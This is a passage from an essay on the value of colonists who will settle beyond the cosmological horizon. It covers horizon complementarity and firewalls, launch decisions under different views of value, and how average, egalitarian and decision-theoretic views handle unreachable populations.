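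Bousso and colleagues suggested that an observer who reaches the edge of the patch that counts merges with the heat of the horizon, so a familiar physical process would explain why the observer's time ends. This is worse for the colonists than Susskind's proposal, in which they notice nothing. It is close to model B of the worked example, where matter vanishes at the crossing, but it also applies to Earth, since nobody there can tell how close Earth is to the edge. Another possible conclusion is that a counting rule with such a consequence is wrong.

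### Firewalls and the weaker case for complementarity in cosmology

Joseph Polchinski and three colleagues raised the main objection to complementarity in 2012. It concerns entanglement, a quantum link between two systems in which neither has a definite state of its own. A system that is entangled as strongly as possible with one partner cannot be entangled with another. For someone to fall smoothly into a black hole, the radiation leaving the horizon must be entangled this strongly with a partner just inside. But for information to escape from an old black hole, the same radiation must be entangled this strongly with the radiation that left earlier, which the link with the partner inside rules out.

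Susskind could not easily reply that nobody sees both links, because one person might collect the early radiation, decode it and then jump in. Polchinski and colleagues suggested that the inner link breaks. The horizon would then be full of high-energy particles, a "firewall" that would burn up anyone who reached it. Few physicists liked this conclusion, but they disagreed about what was wrong with the argument.

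A firewall at the cosmological horizon would kill the colonists on the way, but our own survival is a reason to doubt that one exists. Every place is on the horizon of observers somewhere, and Earth is now crossing the horizon of any observers who live 16.5 billion light years away.

The firewall argument does not transfer easily either. It requires a traveller to collect at least half of the information in the black hole before jumping in. For the cosmological horizon, that would be about half of 10¹²² bits, more than any device that fits inside the horizon could store.

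But these differences also weaken the case for complementarity in cosmology. A black hole evaporates, so its information has to come out or disappear, and this dilemma led Susskind to his proposal. The cosmological horizon in the standard model settles at a fixed size and never evaporates. The ship's information does not have to come back, so the senders could say that it went with the ship, and there would be no copy to violate quantum theory. Physicists also have detailed mathematical models of black holes in which information escapes, but only in universes without accelerating expansion. They have no comparably complete theory for a universe like ours.

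### Observers in de Sitter space and closed universes

In 2022, Chandrasekaran, Longo, Penington and Witten studied the region inside the horizon of de Sitter space, which is empty and expands exponentially. Nothing in that region serves as a fixed reference for positions and times, and they found that without an observer there are no meaningful quantities to measure. When they added a simple observer with a clock, they could define such quantities and compare the entropies of different states.

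A related puzzle concerns closed universes, which are finite and have no edge. Several calculations suggest that the quantum theory of such a universe allows only one state. If so, a happy colony and a miserable one could not correspond to different states. In 2025, Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao proposed changing the rules to treat an observer inside the universe as classical, as we normally treat a measuring device. The theory then allows many distinct states, and the errors in its description shrink exponentially as the observer becomes more complex.

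In these results, facts about the world seem to need an observer, which defenders of observer-based value might welcome. But the observer need not be on Earth, or even be a person. A clock or a large memory is enough, and the colony would have plenty of both. The work also concerns how to write a quantum theory of gravity, and physicists don't know whether our universe is closed.

### Whether complementarity removes the colonists

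A sceptic could take complementarity to imply that the colonists do not survive, because the senders' description is complete and contains heat at the horizon where the ship used to be. This reading would give the relational view of existence some support from physics.

But this reading removes us as well. In the colonists' description, Earth has become heat on their horizon. If being heat in someone else's complete description made a life worthless, our lives would be worthless now, because we are constantly passing beyond distant observers' horizons. The sceptic can avoid this by making value relative to each valuer's region, so that each group matters only in its own region. But that is an additional claim about value, and complementarity doesn't imply it, because complementarity treats both descriptions as equally correct.

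On the other reading, complementarity only forbids adding the two descriptions together. The colonists live full lives in their own description, and it is a mistake to count those lives and the heat at the horizon as two separate things. This reading fits Susskind's proposal better, since he introduced complementarity to preserve the ordinary experience of whoever falls in. It also doesn't make model B more probable, because in model B the colonists' own lives end at the crossing.

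The ban on adding is still a problem for a valuer who totals up happiness across the universe, because there may be no such total if no single description contains both Earth and the later colony. Some comparisons can be made without a total. If a better seal on the ship improves life in the colonists' description and changes nothing in the senders', it is an improvement on any reasonable view. A launch that loses 10 units at home and produces 85 in the colony is harder to judge, because the valuer has to weigh a loss in one description against a gain in another. But people already weigh gains and losses between different lives, and it isn't obvious that weighing them between descriptions is worse.

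If the horizon holds all the information about the colony, then the colony's happiness is there too, in scrambled form. Finding the colonists' value in the senders' description would be the most extreme case of translating values between world models. But preserving the information would not make the colonists safe, just as a burnt diary isn't safe even if its smoke and ash hold everything that was written in it. The senders can call the colonists safe only because nothing burns in the colonists' own description.

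The senders also cannot know whether complementarity applies to their ship. It applies only if the ship crosses a true event horizon, which depends on how dark energy behaves over the whole of the future. If dark energy fades, there was never a horizon to hold the colonists' information, and their greeting will eventually arrive with news of their lives. A sender who trusted the horizon description too early would already have dismissed those lives as heat.

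## What the views recommend when a choice has to be made

The senders must decide whether to launch their ship long before anyone learns what dark energy will do. Suppose the standard model holds, the destination is 12 billion light years away, and model A of the worked example gives the right odds. Launching then leaves people at home 10 units worse off and founds a colony with a 0.9 chance of flourishing (worth 100) and a 0.1 chance of misery (worth −50).

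### One launch under three views

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument and cares about people in general counts the colonists' lives in full. Those lives have an expected value of 85, so the launch is worth its cost.

The sceptic counts only what people on Earth will experience, which excludes the 85 units. The sceptic still launches if people on Earth get enough pleasure from the spectacle, and from the pulses sent early in the voyage, to outweigh the 10 units lost by launching.

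The middle position, which counts what some observer could notice, also gives 85, because the colonists will notice whether they are flourishing. It differs from Yudkowsky's view over things that nobody will ever notice, such as an archive of Earth's music and paintings that a second ship carries to a galaxy without inhabitants. On Yudkowsky's view, a sender who thinks the survival of great art is good in itself can value the archive, because tested laws imply that it will go on existing. On the middle position, the archive has value only to the extent that somebody may find it.

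| View | What it counts | Evidence it needs | When launching pays in model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's argument plus concern for people | The colonists' lives | Tested laws, engineering, news from nearer colonies | When the colony's expected value exceeds 10 (it is 85) |
| Only experience at home matters | Pleasure and cost on Earth | What people on Earth enjoy | When people at home get more than 10 units of pleasure |
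| Some observer's experience matters | What the colonists notice | The same as for Yudkowsky's argument | When the colonists' expected experience is worth more than 10 (it is 85) |

People who agree to launch may still disagree about how to build the ship. Suppose the senders have 5 units left to spend on either the better seal, which raises the colony's expected value by 13.5, or a brighter transmitter, which gives people at home 6 units of extra pleasure. The sceptic buys the transmitter, and supporters of the other two views buy the seal.

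### Evidence that arrives in time

No news of the colony will reach Earth, so the senders must gather all their evidence before departure or from ships still inside the reply limit. If they want to act on the news, they face an even tighter limit. Suppose they send a first ship at almost the speed of light, wait for its report, and only then decide whether to send a second ship to the galaxy 12 billion light years away. The second voyage needs 12 of the 16.5 billion light years that light can still cover, which leaves 4.5 for the first ship's journey and its report, or 2.25 each way. In general, a report can inform a voyage to distance D only if it comes from within

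(16.5 − D)/2

billion light years of Earth. The same limit applies to advice. If the crew ask for help when they are more than 2.25 billion light years away, the answer will never reach their destination.

People at home can still send messages to the colony even though they cannot hear from it. By Ord's figures for cosmic expansion, a signal from Earth can reach that galaxy if it leaves within about 5.3 billion years of the launch. Until then, people at home can broadcast what they learn from nearer colonies, such as a cure for a crop disease. The sceptic has no reason to pay for these broadcasts unless people at home enjoy making them.

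### The cost of waiting

While the senders gather evidence, the region their ships can reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. Ord puts the total loss at about 2 per cent after 100 million years, 20 per cent after a billion and 80 per cent after 10 billion. These percentages are about the same for any ship that travels at 2 per cent of light speed or more.

Thousands of stars pass out of reach every second, but Ord argues that the proportion lost usually matters more than the number. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the quality of what a civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion, or raises its chance of surviving until launch by as much. This comparison assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies settled. A ship bound for a single galaxy faces a deadline instead of a gradual loss. For the galaxy 12 billion light years away,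 that deadline is the same 5.3 billion years.

The worked example shows how much a trial could be worth. If the senders think that model A and model C, in which every colony ends in misery, are equally likely, launching without a trial has an expected value of (75 − 60)/2 = 7.5 per colony. They could instead found one colony in the Virgo cluster and send the other ships only if it flourishes. The chance of a good report is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A good report would rule out model C, and the senders would stay at home if the report were bad, so the expected value rises to 0.45 × 75, or about 34 per colony. Waiting for the journey to Virgo and the reply takes about 100 million years, which puts 2 per cent of the galaxies out of reach and lowers the figure to about 33.

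A trial colony gives evidence only about the period when the senders watch it. A society that flourishes for a thousand years may still collapse after a million. If the senders watched for a billion years, they would lose access to a fifth of the reachable galaxies and would see only a small part of the trillions of years that a colony might last.

### Values that drift

A civilisation with many independent settlements is hard to destroy, but its values may drift until something very different has taken its place. Ord finds it unclear whether this drift would generally be for the better or worse. He adds that after a large enough change, we might be tempted to say that the original civilisation had not survived.

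How far values drift in transit depends on how much time passes on board. Heyl calculated that the crew of a ship that keeps accelerating could cross billions of light years in less than a century of their own time. At half the speed of light, a voyage that takes a billion years by Earth's clocks takes about 870 million years aboard, long enough for the crew's descendants to forget why the ship left. Traveling faster reduces the drift but takes far more energy and makes collisions with dust more dangerous.

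Most drift would probably happen after arrival. Ord expects that most lives could be lived after the groups of galaxies have become isolated from one another, so a civilisation should start its outposts in a "good societal direction" before then. Neighbouring groups have time to exchange hundreds of messages and replies, but our colony cannot exchange one with Earth, so its founders have to take their laws, schools and libraries with them. Senders who worry about drift could found several colonies close together, which could advise and rescue one another for billions of years after Earth had lost contact with them.

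Whether drift should stop the launch depends on what the senders value. Launching is worthwhile if the colony's expected value is above 10. Let q be the probability that the colony's values drift far from the senders'. If a changed society is as likely to flourish as to be miserable, its expected value is (100 − 50)/2 = 25, so launching is worthwhile even if drift is certain. If drift always leads to misery, the colony's expected value is 85 − 135q, so launching is worthwhile only when q is below about 0.56. A sender who wants to preserve a particular religion might give no value to a happy colony that had abandoned it. For that sender, the colony's expected value is 85(1 − q), so launching is worthwhile only when q is below about 0.88.

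### Miserable colonies that nobody can help

Torres, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, argued in 2018 that settling space would probably create suffering on a vast scale. Colonists would evolve into many species with different cultures and religions, which would fight or live in constant fear of attack. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion that every second of delay in settling space "should be seen as immensely desirable". On Earth, a state can protect people from their neighbours, but in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres thinks the prospects for a cosmic government are poor.

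*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, doubts that such wars would happen. Aggression comes from natural selection, which our descendants may replace with deliberate design. Defenders of a planetary system would have an enormous advantage over an invading fleet, which could instead take resources from billions of undefended stars. The reply also objects that people will become more diverse even if they stay on Earth, so the same argument would justify repressive control here. And if humans stay at home, aliens may fill the universe instead, and their values could produce more suffering than ours.

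The reply concedes that delays of thousands or millions of years between settlements could have at least some of the consequences that Torres fears. Colonies beyond the reply limit are therefore among the most likely to grow apart. But they cannot attack Earth, and colonies in different groups of galaxies lose the ability to attack each other as the groups become isolated. The remaining danger is misery inside a colony, caused by a tyrant or a civil war, for example, because rescuers could not reach it. If rescuers could turn half of all miserable colonies into flourishing ones, the colony's expected value would be 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 instead of 85, so being out of reach lowers its expected value by 7.5 units.

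How much this danger matters depends on how a valuer weighs suffering against happiness. Gottlieb (2023) argues in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that whether to focus on preventing extinction or suffering depends on whether the future's expected value is positive, which depends partly on that weighting. If misery counts w times as much as in model A, the launch is worth 90 − 5w − 10, which is positive when w is below 16.

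Gottlieb also discusses "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On strict versions, creating happy people has no value, since they would have missed nothing if they had never existed. If the misery of people we create still counts, the launch in model A is worth 0.1 × (−50) − 10 = −15. Better engineering could raise this to −10 at most, so launching would be worthwhile only if it benefited existing people, for instance by protecting them from extinction.

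In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a philosopher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Caleb argues that we should not start any effectively irreversible colonisation, which includes founding independent colonies that can expand further, until somebody has demonstrated robust constraints that limit suffering. Nobody at home can confirm that such constraints work in a colony beyond the reply limit. Trials in nearer colonies could satisfy Caleb's condition only if the condition allows us to generalise from them to colonies beyond that limit.

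In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2015), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik expects colonisation to increase total suffering but advises against opposing other people's hopes of reaching space. He recommends working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, rather than working to make sure that it happens. The person who values the launch at −15 can follow this advice. Once others have decided to launch, that person should help to pay for the better seal, because it lowers the chance of misery from 0.1 to 0.01 and is therefore worth 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 units to them.

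### What a costly launch reveals

If a civilisation gives up 10 units to launch a ship it will never hear from, the launch shows only that it expected to gain something worth more than 10 units. That might be the colonists' welfare, but it might also be pride or the admiration of onlookers. A secret launch without a transmitter would be better evidence of concern for the colonists, because the civilisation would receive neither admiration nor signals from the ship. Spending on parts whose quality only the colonists will notice is also good evidence, since people who launched for show would economise on them.

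Even when a launch is secret, an observer can't tell from it how likely the senders think the colony is to survive or how much they value its survival. Senders who give the colony a 0.9 chance of surviving and value its survival at 12 units will give up 10 units to launch it, and so will senders who give it a 0.001 chance and value its survival at 11,000. Others may not value the outcome at all and launch only to keep a promise to the crew.

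Refusing to launch is just as ambiguous. A civilisation that stays at home may be indifferent to the colonists, or it may care about them so much that it will not accept a 0.1 chance of their misery.

### Regions that drop out of the sum

Most of the universe is out of reach of any ship. If people live there, their happiness may matter as much as anybody's, and there may be so many of them that they seem bound to influence what we should do. On additive views they do not. An additive view gives each life a value that depends only on that life, and then adds up the values. Let X be the people who will exist if the senders launch, Y the people who will exist if they stay, and Z everybody whom the choice cannot affect. The advantage of launching is

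[V(X) + V(Z)] − [V(Y) + V(Z)] = V(X) − V(Y).

The distant lives count towards how good the universe is, but they contribute the same value whichever option the senders choose. The senders can therefore choose correctly without knowing whether those people are happy, or whether they exist.

On average views, the goodness of a world is the average welfare of everybody in it, and distant lives do not cancel. If they have an average level of c, adding a population X changes the average by

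(total welfare of X − c·|X|) / (|X| + |Z|),

where |X| and |Z| are the numbers of people in each group. Suppose the ship founds a colony of a billion people (10⁹) at level 6, and there are 10¹² distant lives at level 10. The colony changes the average by 10⁹ × (6 − 10)/(1.001 × 10¹²), so it lowers it by about 0.004. If the distant lives are at level 2 instead, the same colony raises the average by about 0.004. An averagist therefore has to know how well people live in places from which no signal will ever arrive.

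Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general result about such cases. If the background population is large enough, an average view ranks the options as an additive "critical-level" view does, which subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare before adding. The background population does not always have to be enormous. In a case adapted from theirs, 10 billion people at level 1 can either raise themselves to level 2 or stay at level 1 and found colonies of 100 billion people at level 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average is 2 without the colonies and about 1.45 with them, so an averagist chooses to raise the existing people to level 2. If there are also 5 billion distant people at level 0, the averages are about 1.33 and 1.39, so the averagist chooses to found the colonies.

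The real background is probably much larger. Tarsney and Thomas include past lives in it, since we cannot affect those either, and estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The universe also appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we can reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of life is out of reach. The value of c is probably close to zero, and may be slightly negative, if most of these lives belong to small animals that die young, but it could be almost any number if most belong to advanced alien civilisations.

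The size of the background population also affects how much people should sacrifice for the future. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10¹⁰ present people at welfare level 1, a background population at level 0, and 10¹⁷ future people at level 2 who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a probability of one half. They calculate that, with no background population, an averagist should accept a loss of up to two billionths of a unit per present person to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. With 10²⁰ background lives, the acceptable loss is about 0.02 units, which is ten million times as much and nearly the same as on the critical-level view.

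Averagism can recommend disturbing choices when the background population is happy. If the 10¹² distant lives are at level 10, adding a colony of 100 million people in misery at level −20 lowers the average by about 0.003. Adding a colony of a billion people at level 6 lowers it by about 0.004, so an averagist who had to found one of the two colonies would choose the miserable one. Tarsney and Thomas show that such cases arise for many non-additive views.

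### Averaging only over the people we can affect

An averagist could try to keep distant lives from affecting a choice by averaging only over people in the chooser's future light cone. Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then no longer be trying to improve the world as a whole. The rule also makes people who agree about everything work against each other.

In their example, Ann chooses first. She can create one person at level 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at level −1, who will live later. Ben can then create three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If Ann creates the earlier person, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at level 6, which gives Ann an average of (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If she creates the later person, Ben has to include that person in his average, so he creates the three people at level 5, and he and Ann both get an average of (−1 + 15)/4 = 3.5. Ann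 therefore creates the person at level −1. Both would have preferred the person at level 0 followed by the three at level 5, which would give Ann an average of 3.75 and Ben an average of 5.

Averaging over everybody has a different weakness, which is that other people can exploit it. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way is an averagist and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy wants to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could create a huge number of lives barely above level 0 and send us proof. The average would then fall close to 0, and we would favour almost any addition of happy people, just as they do. Andromeda can do this because it will stay in contact with us. A civilisation beyond our event horizon could create the same lives, but the proof would never reach us.

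### Inequality between people who never meet

Derek Parfit tested concern for equality with a case called the Divided World. Two halves of humanity live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed, and neither knows the other exists. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everybody has 145. The second version has a lower average, but anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must regard it as better in at least one respect. Anyone who objects to inequality only when people share a society, or when some exploit others, need not see anything bad about the first version.

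Our colony and a galaxy it can never contact are separated in the same way. To see what follows for somebody who does mind such inequality, take one of the egalitarian views that Tarsney and Thomas discuss. It subtracts from total welfare a penalty proportional to the average gap between people. If the penalty has half its maximum permitted strength and a very large background population is all at level d, each colonist at level w adds

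w − ½|w − d|.

A colonist at level 6 adds 4 units of value whether the distant people are at 10 or at 2, because the gap is the same. But raising that colonist from 6 to 7 is worth 1.5 units if the distant people are at 10, because it narrows the gap, and 0.5 if they are at 2, because it widens the gap. An egalitarian sender could therefore be willing to give up three times as much for the same improvement when the distant people, whom the colonist will never meet, are at 10 rather than 2.

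Tarsney and Thomas show that many egalitarian views agree with "prioritarian" ones when the background population is large. Prioritarians give more weight to helping someone the worse off that person is, without comparing them with anyone else. Parfit's analogy was that people high on a mountain struggle to breathe because the air is thin there, and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian can ignore distant lives because the view is additive, but an egalitarian must still consider them because they determine how much priority each colonist gets.

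Not every view agrees. Tarsney and Thomas describe one that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. When the background population is large, the view implies that adding one excellent life slightly worse than the best distant life can do so much harm that no number of even better lives makes up for it, which they say "seems crazy".

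### An infinite background

These results assume a finite number of people, but space may be infinite and contain infinitely many inhabited galaxies. Total happiness could then be infinite whether or not the senders launch, and subtracting one infinite total from another gives no answer. An additive valuer can instead compare the two outcomes life by life and add up the differences. The difference is zero for everyone the launch doesn't affect, so only the finitely many lives it changes count toward the sum.

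Averagism has more trouble with an infinite population, because adding a billion people does not change the average. It therefore gives no reason to favor or oppose any launch, or to prevent any disaster on Earth. Tarsney and Thomas suggest applying the critical-level view to the finite part we can affect. But that requires an average for the infinite part, and they note that it is unclear how to define one.

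Suppose infinitely many distant lives have a welfare level of 10 and infinitely many have a level of 2. If we count them alternately, the average approaches 6. If we count two of the happier lives for each of the others, it approaches about 7.3, although both methods eventually count everybody. Adding a colony at level 7 improves the world under the first method and makes it worse under the second. Averaging over larger and larger spheres around Earth would settle the order. Spheres around any other place would give the same result if happier and less happy galaxies are evenly mixed on large scales, but nobody can observe whether they are.

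### Choices as evidence about distant choosers

A choice on Earth cannot affect regions beyond our reach, but it might still be evidence about what happens there. In a large enough universe, some civilisations beyond the horizon probably reason much as we do. If we decide to help someone after weighing certain arguments, we have some reason to expect similar civilisations weighing the same arguments to help too. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects.

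This evidence makes little difference to whether an additive valuer should launch. If a thousand similar civilisations face the same choice, one launch is evidence that all thousand will launch, each gaining a colony worth 85 units and giving up 10, so launching is still worthwhile.

It makes more difference when civilisations want different things. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that they can cooperate without making contact. Suppose we care most about art and a distant civilisation cares most about preventing suffering, and both care about these things wherever they occur. We can prevent suffering here while they create art there. Suppose also that each can give up 10 units by its own standards to do something worth 30 by the other's. If both help, each ends up 20 units better off than if neither does.

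Let p be the probability that the other civilisation helps if we do, and r the probability that it helps if we do not. Evidential decision theory tells us to help when

30(p − r) > 10,

so when our helping makes theirs more probable by more than a third. If a thousand such civilisations exist and each would create art worth 30 units to us, an increase of one in 3,000 for each is enough. Oesterheld concludes that we should act on a compromise between our own values and those of others who reason in this way. To do so, we would have to work out what people beyond the horizon value, and we could never check the answer.

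A causal decision theorist replies that if we help, we lose 10 units and get nothing in return, so we do better by keeping them whether or not the others help. Our helping may be evidence that the others help too, but it does not cause them to. Decision theorists often illustrate this with an imaginary gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking might be evidence that you lack the gene, but it would not protect you from cancer.

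Evidential decision theorists can answer that a smoker who has already noticed the desire learns nothing more about the gene by choosing. A civilisation doesn't know the result of its own reasoning until it has finished, so its choice can still give it evidence about others who reason alike. They add that civilisations that follow evidential decision theory can expect to receive more help. Causal decision theorists can accept both points and still deny that helping is rational, because a civilisation that kept its 10 units would have received the same help from the others.

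The disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory also affects whether unreachable regions can be ignored when comparing options. If the senders' choice is evidence about a large share of distant lives, an evidential averagist cannot treat those lives as fixed. If it is evidence about infinitely many civilisations, even an additive valuer who compares outcomes life by life may find an infinite difference between the options. A causal decision theorist avoids both problems, because the senders' choice can affect only lives that a ship or signal from Earth can reach.
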